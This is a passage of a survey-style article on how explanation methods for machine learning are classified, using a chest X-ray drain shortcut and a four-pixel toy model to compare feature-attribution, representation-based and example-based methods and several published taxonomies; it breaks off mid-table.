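# Taxonomies of explanation methods for machine learning: feature importance, representation analysis and examples

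## What an explanation method explains, and with what

An explanation method in machine learning is a procedure that takes a model and produces an account, for a human reader, of why the model gives the outputs it does. The demand for such accounts comes mostly from neural networks, because engineers choose how a network learns but nobody writes the rules it ends up applying. Christoph Molnar points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that a single prediction can also involve millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. Research on this problem is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. Some methods colour the parts of an image that mattered for a prediction, others show that a network internally distinguishes striped animals from plain ones, and others retrieve old cases that resemble the new one. The methods can be sorted by whether they point to features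 of the input (importance-based), what the model's internal activations encode (representation-based), or data points (example-based).

### The parts of a trained model

A model receives a list of numbers, its input features. For an image, these are pixel values; for a sentence, they stand for words or fragments of words (tokens); for a bank customer, they are the columns of a table. In a neural network, the numbers pass through layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the activations for an input together form the model's representation of it. The last layer gives the output, for instance a score for each possible diagnosis.

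A training procedure runs through a large set of examples, usually with the right answers attached, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a training set of n data points, a model f with parameters θ (the weights) fitted to them, and an output f(x) for a new input x, which is the output to be explained. Once training ends, engineers can delete every example and the model will still run, because the data's whole effect on it is in the weights. Since the model no longer contains the examples, anyone who cites one to explain an output has to reconstruct the connection between them.

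### One X-ray explained three ways

Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is visible on an X-ray. A hospital's archive therefore holds many chest X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" that show patients already being treated, and a network trained on that archive to detect pneumothorax can score well by detecting tubes.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, documented the effect in a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The group then labelled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the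 network scores a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The cases without a drain are the dangerous ones because they have not yet been treated.

That was in 2019, and newer networks can still learn the same shortcut. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a network on data they had deliberately skewed so that three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and three quarters of the other cases did not. The AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.226 on images with only one of the two. The second figure is far worse than guessing because the network mostly ranked patients with a drain and no pneumothorax above patients with a pneumothorax and no drain. Given the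 deliberate skew and a test set of only 100 images, these results show how heavily a network can rely on the drain, but they are little evidence of how often networks in hospitals do so.

Suppose such a network gives a high pneumothorax score to an X-ray that shows a drain, and a radiologist wants to know why.

A feature-importance explanation, or feature attribution, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For the X-ray, each pixel gets a score, and software draws the scores over the image as colours. The result is a heatmap, or saliency map, which in this invented case has a bright streak along the tube. The simplest way to get the scores is to cover one patch of the image at a time with grey and record how far the output drops. Grey is the baseline, the reference input that represents the patch being absent, and a different baseline can give different scores.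 The explanation is always a list of one number per input dimension, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that such a list does not in itself let anyone predict an output from an input. Heatmaps nonetheless dominate the work on radiographs, according to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025).

A representation-based explanation describes what the model's activations encode. An analyst could run X-rays with and without drains through the network and train a probe, a small classifier that sees only the activations, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations carry information about drains. A direction in activation space that separates the two groups is called a concept activation vector. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used one for pacemakers to mark out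 the pacemaker in individual chest radiographs. An analyst with no particular property in mind can instead train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large learned set, and then examine what each feature responds to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten such features recovered 87.8% of the full representations' performance on downstream tasks.

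What a network encodes is a separate question from what its output depends on, and the drain case shows that the answers can be very different. When Kina and Petersen rescaled their network's scores separately for images with and without a drain, the AUC on the mismatched images rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The network had therefore detected signs of the disease itself, but the drain's larger effect on the final score had masked them.

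An example-based explanation points to data points, either real or made for the purpose. Training-data attribution would score every training image by how much it changed this prediction, and many of the highest-scoring images would presumably show drains. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes three other forms used on medical images. One is a set of similar past cases. Another is the prototype, a data point, or part of one, chosen to represent a class or the model's reason. The third is the counterfactual example, an input similar to the given one but with a different output, such as the same X-ray with the tube painted out and a low score. These forms can also be combined with importance scores. *CheXtriev* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the radiographs most similar to a new one, then covers anatomical regions of a retrieved image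 in turn to find which ones make the two images similar. All of these methods assume that a person can understand a data point by looking at it, as *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) remarks. That is true of an X-ray but probably not of a row of several hundred sensor readings.

In the invented case, every method points to the drain, but the results require different amounts of interpretation. The heatmap shows a bright streak, which somebody who knows X-rays has to recognise as a tube. The reader has to work out what the past cases have in common. The probe's result is already labelled "chest drain" because the analyst supplied that label at the start.

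A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise across many inputs, such as "striped", "past tense" or "contains a chest drain". A high-level explanation is stated in concepts rather than pixels, tokens or unlabelled units. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue for such explanations because people reason in concepts, while weights on individual pixels can only show which parts of one particular image mattered. Somebody has to supply the concepts, though. In the study of tissue slides, they include necrosis and the border of a tumour, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that such concepts must be labelled to produce explanations that clinicians can audit directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "concept" more widely, for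 any distinct, reusable unit of information in a network, whether or not people have a description for it. A concept in this wider sense can be used in a high-level explanation only once somebody has described it.

### Distinctions that cut across the three kinds

Most of the explanations just described are post hoc, meaning that an analyst computes them for a model that is already trained. The alternative is a built-in explanation, where the designers choose a model whose workings a person can read. Short decision trees and linear regressions with few coefficients qualify, and some neural networks come close. One such network is ProtoPNet, which *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes. It compares every region of an image with a small set of learned prototypes, keeps the best match for each prototype, and computes the class scores as a weighted sum of those matches, so the resemblance between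 a region and a prototype is part of the calculation. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) instead uses a first network to predict 11 named concepts from the X-ray and a second stage to derive the diagnosis from them.

The same set of example images can be a built-in or a post hoc explanation. *Searching for Pneumothorax in Half a Million Chest X-Ray Images* (Sze-To and Tizhoosh, 2020) searched an archive of 551,383 X-rays for the images most similar to a new one, then used a vote among the top matches to decide whether the new image showed a pneumothorax. Those matches are a built-in explanation because they alone determined the result. If the same images were shown beside the output of a separately trained classifier, they would be a post hoc explanation and might not reflect how that classifier computed its score.

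A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. The heatmap for one patient is local, while the probe's result is global because it describes how the network encodes drains wherever they occur. A radiologist treating a patient wants a local explanation, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software would find a global one more useful.

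Methods also differ in the access they require. Covering patches with grey only requires submitting images and reading the scores, so it works on any model, including one that a company offers only through a web interface. Molnar calls such methods model-agnostic. A probe needs the activations. Many of the faster heatmap techniques need gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a pixel or an activation, and computing them normally requires access to the network's internals. So only some importance-based methods work without internal access. Training-data attribution requires the training set as well, which its owners may not want to share.

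The remaining two terms, faithful and plausible, describe the quality of an explanation. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, define an explanation as something both comprehensible to humans and an accurate proxy of the model. An explanation can meet one of these requirements without the other. It is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces a person. If the model's score came from the drain, a heatmap that highlights the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look for a pneumothorax, is plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap that highlights the drain would be faithful, but a reader who has never heard of the shortcut might dismiss it as a software bug. To test faithfulness, an analyst has to intervene, for example by deleting the features with the highest scores and checking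 that the output changes as expected. Testing plausibility only requires a reader to find the explanation convincing, and Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods this way.

People easily take a plausible explanation as evidence that the prediction is correct, which is a separate question. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this inference on two networks and three sites. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the peak of the heatmap (from Grad-CAM, a common gradient technique) fell inside the reference region for 57.5% of findings with the better network, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The paper also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct alarms from false ones. For the better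 network, at the hospital that had supplied the training data, the AUC was 0.484, no better than guessing. At one of the two outside sites, the measure carried some signal for that network, but less than the network's own confidence did. Adding it to confidence never improved error detection by more than a negligible amount. The maps did depend on what the network had learned, since resetting its final layer to random values removed nearly all their resemblance to the originals.

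### A model with four pixels

Nobody can check an explanation of an X-ray network by hand. The following model is small enough for that. Its input is an image of two rows and two columns:

| x1 | x2 |
|---|---|
| x3 | x4 |

Each pixel is 1 if it is lit and 0 if it is dark. The model has one hidden layer with two units, h1 and h2, and one output, f:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x3 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x2 + x4 − 1)

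f = h1 + h2

Here max(0, …) means "the number, or zero if the number is negative". The four pixels are the input features, and the pair (h1, h2) is the model's representation of an image. Every weight is 1 or 0 (for example, x2 has weight 0 in h1), and each hidden unit adds a constant of −1. These values were set by hand rather than learned through training.

A forward pass computes an output from an input. For a line down the left side, x1 and x3 are 1 and the other two pixels are 0. Then h1 = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h2 = max(0, 0 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the output is 1 + 0 = 1. For a horizontal line along the top, x1 and x2 are 1. Each hidden unit receives one lit pixel, so both equal max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, and the output is 0.

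| Image | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal line (top) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal (top left to bottom right) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four images have exactly two lit pixels, so the number of lit pixels cannot explain why their outputs differ. The model detects vertical lines, and the other twelve possible images confirm this. Any image with one complete column gives 1, even if a pixel is lit beside it. The fully lit image gives 2, and every image without a complete column gives 0. "Vertical line" is a concept in the sense defined above, but it does not appear in the three formulas.

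## How explanation methods have been classified

Explanation methods can be sorted in many ways, including by what they point to, how they extract information from the model, the form of the result, the problem a user wants to solve, or the strength of the causal claim they support. There are now so many schemes that researchers also review the existing surveys. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) merges the categories of more than 50 surveys and cites an earlier study by Vilone and Longo that covered 53 surveys.

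### Classifications from 2016 to 2021

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparent models from post hoc explanations. A model can be transparent as a whole, if a person could work through it in reasonable time; in its parts, if each weight or rule has a meaning; or in its training algorithm. Post hoc explanations include text, visualisations of what a model has learned, local explanations and explanations by example. These classes overlap, a flaw shared by several later schemes. "Local" describes how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, while "text" describes its form, so a sentence explaining a model's output for one patient's X-ray belongs to both classes.

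*Explaining Explanations* (2018), by Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, classifies explanations by what they explain. Some explain a network's processing (why this input leads to that output), such as a heatmap of an X-ray. Others explain its representations (what information the network holds), such as a probe for chest drains. A third class contains systems designed to produce explanations.

*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) sorts methods by the problem they solve. A user may want a readable imitation of the whole model, a reason for one outcome, a view of some property of the model (such as how the output changes as one feature varies), or a model that is transparent from the start. The scheme doesn't specify what an explanation consists of, so either feature scores or a similar past case could serve as a reason for one outcome.

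Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller (2019) sorted explanation methods by technique. Perturbation methods change the input, for example by covering patches of an X-ray with grey. Other methods use the model's structure, for example by computing gradients. A third group builds a surrogate, a simpler and more readable model that imitates the original. The last class, meta-explanation, aggregates explanations produced by other methods.

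Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) arranged methods in a tree. They first separated transparent models from post hoc methods, then divided the post hoc methods into model-agnostic ones and model-specific ones, which work only on certain types of model. The next level contains explanation by simplification (their name for surrogates), feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. For model-specific methods, they added further classes, including explanation by example and architecture modification, in which an engineer alters a complex model to make it easier to explain.

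Schwalbe and Finzel found most taxonomies shallow, confined to a subfield, or little more than the chapter outline of a survey. Each of the five most detailed collections of traits they examined included some that the other four lacked. They therefore compiled their own taxonomy of traits and used it to describe more than 50 methods. Two familiar traits are locality and portability (whether a method needs access to the model's internals). Others concern what is being explained, the component that produces the explanation, or how the result is evaluated. They call the taxonomy complete only with respect to the literature they searched, so it would lack any trait that every earlier survey had overlooked.

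### Four ways to build a taxonomy

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examined why classification schemes differ, using eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Speith chose papers he considered representative rather than searching systematically. These papers shared only a few distinctions: built-in versus post hoc, model-agnostic versus model-specific, and local versus global. Even these distinctions depend on the case. A decision tree with thousands of branches is nominally a built-in explanation, but nobody can read it whole, so it may need post hoc methods of its own. A person could still follow the path of a single decision through it.

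Beyond that common core, he found four approaches to building a taxonomy, and he matched each one to a group of readers.

The functioning-based approach classifies methods by how they get information out of the model. His main example is Samek and Müller's scheme, to which he adds two of Arrieta's classes, architecture modification and examples. He removes surrogates because a surrogate is the product of a method, and an analyst can create one by perturbation or by using the model's structure. He recommends this approach to people who want to develop new methods, since it shows them the working principles already in use.

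The result-based approach sorts methods by what the user receives. John McDermid and colleagues (2021) use three classes: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. The approach suits someone choosing a method for an application, who usually knows what kind of explanation the users need. Speith thinks examples and importance scores require little background in machine learning, whereas a surrogate model requires a reader who knows how to probe it.

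The conceptual approach classifies each method along several independent dimensions instead of placing it in one list. The core dimensions are the shared distinctions above, and anyone can add more. Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo (2021) added output format, which can be numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach (2020) described more than 30 dimensions and gave some of them intermediate values, such as "cohort" between local and global. Speith considers this approach the best for a solid overview of the field and a good start for interdisciplinary work, but he warns that the core dimensions are technical. A psychologist might care more about how an explanation connects with the way people understand things.

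The mixed approach combines the other three in one tree, as Arrieta and colleagues did. Plamen Angelov and colleagues (2021) and Vaishak Belle and Ioannis Papantonis (2021) drew similar trees with the same four classes at the bottom. Speith recommends these papers to newcomers because they cover many methods, but he later calls what their trees imply highly misleading. Both judgements can hold only if newcomers use the papers as catalogues of methods and distrust the trees.

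### One method in several classes

He then compared where the papers had put the same well-known methods. These five show the conflicts most clearly:

- LIME perturbs one input many times, fits a small readable model to the resulting outputs, and reports that model's weights as importance scores.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for an input with its activations for a baseline and carries the differences back to the input features.
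- Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.
- Counterfactual explanations are altered inputs such as the X-ray with its tube painted out.
- TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user has defined.

The table gives the placements that Speith recorded. A dash means that he lists no placement for the method in that paper.

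| Method | Angelov | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo (output format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates | Mixed |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations | Visual |
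| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – | – |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |

Some of the disagreement is only about names. "Surrogate model", "simplification" and "surrogates" all refer to one class, so LIME's four placements outside the output-format column are really two. Differences in naming are harmless when the names are similar. SHAP, which divides an output among the input features, appears under "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance", and a reader would guess that these mean the same thing.

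DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are harder to classify, and two papers with comparable subclasses place them in opposite ways. McDermid and colleagues count DeepLIFT as a perturbation method and integrated gradients as a gradient method. Samek and Müller count integrated gradients as a perturbation method and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the model's structure. Neither classification is plainly wrong, because both methods compare the input with a baseline, which resembles a perturbation, and both use the inside of the network to do it. People will therefore disagree when a scheme forces them to choose one label.

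Different taxonomies put counterfactuals in unrelated categories, and the same is true of TCAV. Belle and Papantonis also classify counterfactuals inconsistently within their own paper, as a local explanation in the overview and under simplification in the text.

### Why the placements conflict

The most common cause is that authors treat overlapping classes as exclusive. In the four-pixel model, for example, the left line has x1 and x3 lit, and the output is 1. If an analyst switches x1 off, h1 becomes max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and the output falls to 0. The analyst can report this as a feature importance score for x1, since removing it lowers the output by 1, or show the new image, in which only x3 is lit, as a counterfactual example. Both use the same calculation, which is also a perturbation and a local explanation.

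A second cause is that the mixed trees put answers to different questions side by side. "Local" is a scope, "visual" is an output format, "simplification" is a procedure or its product, and "feature relevance" is a result. Speith points out that LIME plausibly fits all four. The layout also rules out some combinations without basis. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, show local and visual explanation only under model-agnostic methods, but a gradient heatmap of one X-ray is local, visual and specific to neural networks.

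Some of the names are also misleading. "Explanation by simplification" could easily be taken to mean simplifying the original model, which is closer to architecture modification. Speith also considers "transparent model" a poor term. A deep network whose weights are all visible is transparent in one ordinary sense of the word, but a person looking at those weights still cannot understand it.

Much of the remaining disagreement between taxonomies comes from their different purposes, which Speith accepts. A paper for engineers and a paper for regulators should not have the same categories. But he was surprised that the papers disagreed about their most important categories and not just the details.

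### Three proposed remedies

His first remedy is a combined taxonomy that starts from the conceptual approach and adds dimensions for functioning, result, output format, type of problem and type of input data. A method can have more than one value on a dimension. Under this taxonomy, LIME is post hoc, model-agnostic and local, it works by perturbation, and its result is both a surrogate and a set of importance scores. Most of the conflicts in the table disappear because the competing labels now belong to separate dimensions.

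Speith's new taxonomy does not remove all the conflicts over where methods belong. He assigns both counterfactuals and TCAV to feature relevance, arguing that a counterfactual shows which input values would have to change and TCAV shows how relevant a user-defined concept is. He suggests subclasses to separate features the input already has from those a user constructs. But McDermid and colleagues had grouped counterfactuals with examples, so his taxonomy adds another conflicting placement. The underlying disagreement is over whether a changed image counts as an example or as a statement about the pixels that changed, which rearranging a taxonomy's dimensions will not settle.

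The second remedy is a public database that classifies as many methods as possible and lets people search, sort and compare them. A taxonomy with only a few classified examples remains theoretical, as he puts it. Sokol and Flach's long descriptions of individual methods were a start. The third remedy is a decision tree whose questions lead a user to a suitable type of method. A high-level question might be whether the system already exists or is still to be designed. The same question may come up in several branches, and high-stakes fields such as medicine might need their own trees because some methods would not be acceptable there.

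Speith also considers sorting methods by fidelity, his term for faithfulness. He expects model-specific methods to be more faithful because they use the model's internals. This is reasonable, but access to the internals doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite tests in which some attribution methods were insensitive to the model's parameters.

### Classifications since 2025

ISO and IEC jointly published an international specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, in September 2025. Its introduction describes the field's terminology as inconsistent and offers a taxonomy it calls non-exhaustive, meant to help organisations comply with regulatory requirements.

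This "property taxonomy" follows the conceptual approach. ISO/IEC groups the properties under four headings. Explanation needs include the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information. Forms of explanation are numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based, and interactive tools. Technical approaches are empirical analysis, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, and designs in which the architecture or the task supplies the explanation. Technical constraints cover how general a method is and its requirements for transparency and display. The taxonomy lists the audience's expertise as a separate property, which partly answers the complaint that such schemes are too technical. The list of forms still mixes levels of classification, since a counterfactual X-ray would be both visual and example-based.

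ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of the specification also distinguishes a rationale for a single decision from a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision process, while a justification is information sufficient to choose the decision, with no assumption about what affected the process. The draft defines an explanation as expressing either one in a form that people can understand. A radiologist's good reason for diagnosing pneumothorax could therefore count as an explanation of the network's output even if the network had relied on the drain. Bodria and colleagues define an explanation more strictly, requiring it to be an accurate proxy of the model.

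*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) organises metrics that evaluate explanations automatically, without human subjects. It collects metrics from 362 publications and condenses them into 41 groups. To show which metrics suit which explanations, it classifies explanations into five types. Three are feature attributions, concept explanations (which usually come from the model's intermediate representations) and example explanations (counterfactuals, prototypes and influential training samples). The other two are white-box surrogates and natural language explanations, which the model itself or a separate language model generates to justify or explain an output.

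Dembinsky and colleagues state that the types can overlap and that others may add more. LIME is again their example of overlap, because it is a surrogate that yields attributions. They do not count a template that turns importance scores into sentences as a natural language explanation, because the sentences add no information to the scores. Unlike Lipton's, their list does not separate local from global explanations. This helps with concepts, because a network can detect a concept in a single image, which is local, while the concept's contribution to the model's behaviour is global.

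Barez and colleagues classify families of methods by the evidence they provide, from correlational to causal. Their survey concerns mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of networks. They call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals, such as neurons, activations or learned parameters, and supports causal claims by intervening, for instance by deleting a component and checking what changes. Behavioural methods examine only inputs and outputs. Input attribution identifies which parts of the input matter but not the computation between input and output. Mechanistic methods are at the causal end and include sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, the search for the connected components responsible for a behaviour.

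Concept-based methods are an intermediate case. A probe or a concept activation vector examines the network's internal activations, but typically shows only that they correlate with a property. If the analyst then pushes the activations along the concept's direction, or removes the components associated with it, and the output changes accordingly, the work becomes mechanistic. A method's family can therefore depend on what the analyst does next. Likewise, a sparse autoencoder that nobody has followed up with an intervention meets only the first criterion. The survey nevertheless lists sparse autoencoders with the mechanistic methods, while acknowledging that many of the features they extract may be non-causal or illusory.

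Training-data attribution is not mechanistic in Barez and colleagues' terms. Many of its techniques use gradients or search the training text for matching passages, and they attribute the behaviour entirely to the data, leaving out the computation in between. This does not make the evidence weak, because retraining a model without certain examples is also an intervention, though on the data. The survey still gives the subject a chapter because researchers increasingly combine the two approaches. They analyse the internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the data to test it.

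### Where features, activations and data points appear

The table compares these schemes with the division into input features, activations and data points. The entries for Lipton are approximate because his classes do not match this division.

| Classification | Sorts by | Input features | Activations | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency, then type of post hoc explanation | Within "local explanations" | Within "visualisation" | "Explanation by example" |
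| Gilpin | What the explanation is about | Within "processing" | "Representations" | No class |
| Guidotti | Problem to solve | No main class | No main class | No main class |
| Samek and Müller | Technique | Split across techniques | No class | No class |
| Arrieta | Several things at once | "Feature relevance" | No class in the main tree | "Explanation by example" |
| McDermid | Result | "Feature importance" | No class | "Examples" |
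| Speith | Separate dimensions | "Feature relevance" | Within "feature relevance" | "Examples" |
| ISO/IEC | Needs, forms, approaches, constraints | No heading in the property taxonomy | No heading in the property taxonomy | "Example-based" form |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Approach or result | "Feature attributions" | "Concept explanations" | "Example explanations" |
| Barez and colleagues | Evidence | "Input attribution" | Split between "concept-based" and "mechanistic" | Outside the families |

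Only the five-type scheme of Dembinsky and colleagues has a separate class of equal rank for each of the three kinds of explanation (features, activations and examples). Its other two classes are surrogates and natural language. The table of techniques by Zhang and colleagues comes close, but it has model components instead of activations. Activations are the kind that the other schemes most often omit. For instance, the ISO/IEC draft defines feature-based explanation but has no entry for concept-based explanation. The newness of the methods cannot fully explain the omission, since Gilpin and colleagues had a class for representations in 2018. Part of the reason may be that research on the inside of networks developed in separate communities that often treated their work as unrelated, a history that Barez and colleagues recount.

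The three-way division has no obvious place for the two additional types in *Unifying VXAI*, which is a fair objection to it. Where a surrogate belongs depends on the kind of model it is. LIME's linear weights are scores for input features, so LIME is importance-based. A decision tree that imitates a network also refers to input features, but it fits less well because it gives rules instead of a score for each feature. Generated text has no fixed place. A sentence about an X-ray might mention a region of the image, a drain or an earlier patient, so a reader would have to classify it by the claim it makes.

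### What a taxonomy can be judged by

The most basic requirement of a taxonomy is that two people who know the definitions and the method should put it in the same class. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients have been classified in conflicting ways, which is evidence that this requirement has not been met. Sorting methods by one property at a time helps, as does allowing two labels for a method that does two things.

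Completeness is a less reliable guide, because a more complete taxonomy can be harder to use. Sokol and Flach's 30-odd dimensions leave out very little, but Speith objects that nobody can keep track of them all, so readers lose the overview. He argues that a taxonomy must omit some aspects to be useful in practice, and that which ones to omit depends on the reader's purpose.

Knowing a method's class should also let the reader infer something they did not need to know to classify it. The most practical inference would be how to check the explanation, and the metric counts of Dembinsky and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Of their 41 groups of metrics, 19 suit only one type of explanation. Fifteen of these are for examples and surrogates, three for feature attributions, one for concept explanations and none for natural language explanations. Examples therefore seem to deserve their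 own class, since checking them requires different metrics. Concept explanations look much less distinct. The reviewers consider 22 groups of metrics usable for them, and 21 of those also work for feature attributions, which would favour treating a concept as another kind of feature. However, most of that overlap is projected, because the reviewers found reports of actual use on concept explanations for only six groups.

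Barez and colleagues judge a classification by whether a method's class lets readers predict which conclusions its results support. By this standard, representation analysis and feature importance belong in different classes. A successful probe for chest drains does not show whether the pneumothorax score depends on them. Covering the drain with grey shows that the score changes, but not whether the network represents drains as such or only responds to a bright line at that spot.

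## Placing a method: questions to ask in order

Taxonomies often conflict because they use one label for several facts about a method. The six questions below separate those facts. A method is importance-based, representation-based or example-based depending on what its explanation points to. The answers to the other five questions describe the method further but do not change its category.

1. What does the explanation point to: features of the input, the model's internal activations or components, or data points? Judge this by the result the reader receives, not by the calculation behind it. Grad-CAM, for example, computes gradients with respect to the activations of a late layer, uses them to weight that layer's outputs, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The reader gets a heatmap over the input, so Grad-CAM is importance-based.

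2. What does the analyst vary to get it: the input, the activations (or the components that produce them), or the training set? The answer usually matches what the explanation points to, but not always. A counterfactual example is a data point that the analyst gets by varying an input. Changes to training data need a fuller description. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a model's behaviour affects the data it later learns from, an analyst who deletes one early experience must also decide whether the later ones stay as recorded or the altered learner collects new ones.

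3. By which technique: removal, a gradient, or a fitted simple model? Removal takes something away and measures how the output changes. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change. A fitted simple model learns from many removals to predict the output. Some methods use none of these, such as a search for similar past cases.

4. Does it explain one prediction or many? A unit in an X-ray network can have one score for its part in a single diagnosis and another for its effect on accuracy over a whole test set.

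5. What access does it need? Besides outputs, activations, gradients or the training set, a method may need copies of the weights saved during training (checkpoints) or the means to train the model again. A hospital that bought its X-ray software may have only the outputs.

6. In what vocabulary is the result stated, and who supplied it? Pixels come with the input format. The label "chest drain" comes from the analyst who sorted the X-rays. The features of a sparse autoencoder have no names until somebody examines them. This answer determines whether the explanation is high-level.

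### The same techniques on three objects

The object an explanation points to and the technique behind it need separate questions because the same technique can score very different things. Zhang and colleagues argue this for three research areas that developed largely separately: feature attribution, training-data attribution (data attribution for short) and component attribution, which scores internal parts of the model, such as neurons or layers. Researchers in all three use perturbation (mostly removal), gradients and linear approximation. The position paper supports its argument with a table of published methods sorted by technique and object, not a new experiment. Three rows of that table show how similar the methods are across the three areas.

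One row contains the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its players. It averages what a player adds to each possible group of the others, so it accounts for players who are useful only in combination. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, the players are input features and the payoff is one prediction. In *Data Shapley* (2019), the players are sources of training data and the payoff is the performance of a model trained on them. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), the players are the filters of an image network, which are small pattern detectors applied across the whole image. Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images. Removing the ten highest-scoring of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing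 twenty random filters did not change accuracy.

The averaging is the same in all three cases, but removal means something different in each. To remove a pixel, an analyst has to choose a baseline to replace it. Removing a training point means training a new model, and n points have 2ⁿ possible subsets. When Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter, they left all the other weights unchanged, because retraining the network for every subset would have taken too much computation.

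Another row puts integrated gradients beside TracIn, a method for scoring training examples that Garima, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Both rest on the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up a function's gradients along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends. For integrated gradients, the path runs from a baseline to the input, and the method divides the difference in output among the input features. For TracIn, the path is the training run, and the difference is the fall in the model's loss (its error against the correct answer) on the example to be explained. Each training step uses known examples, so TracIn can credit the step's effect to them. In an idealised version with one example per step, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine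 Learning* (2023) calls TracIn the integrated gradients of training samples.

Integrated gradients, however, follows a path through inputs that the analyst constructs, such as progressively brighter versions of an image, whereas TracIn follows weights that the model actually had. An analyst also may not need to vary anything. TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the weights over time, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts it with methods that define influence through changes to the training set. The practical version of TracIn uses only saved checkpoints, which Barez and colleagues warn may make its estimates less accurate.

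LIME, datamodels and COAR (component attribution via regression) are the closest match. All three fit a linear model to zeros and ones that record what is absent or present, and use its coefficients as scores. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied this to training examples, and *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applied it to components. Both papers tested their methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images.

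| Method | Meaning of a zero | How the analyst gets one observation for the fit | Observations in a CIFAR-10 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A part of the input is absent | Run the model on the altered input | – |
| Datamodels | A training example is absent | Train a new model and run it on the input | 300,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images |
| COAR | A component's weights are zero | Run the altered model on the input | 50,000 runs per image, each with a random tenth of 2,306 filters set to zero |

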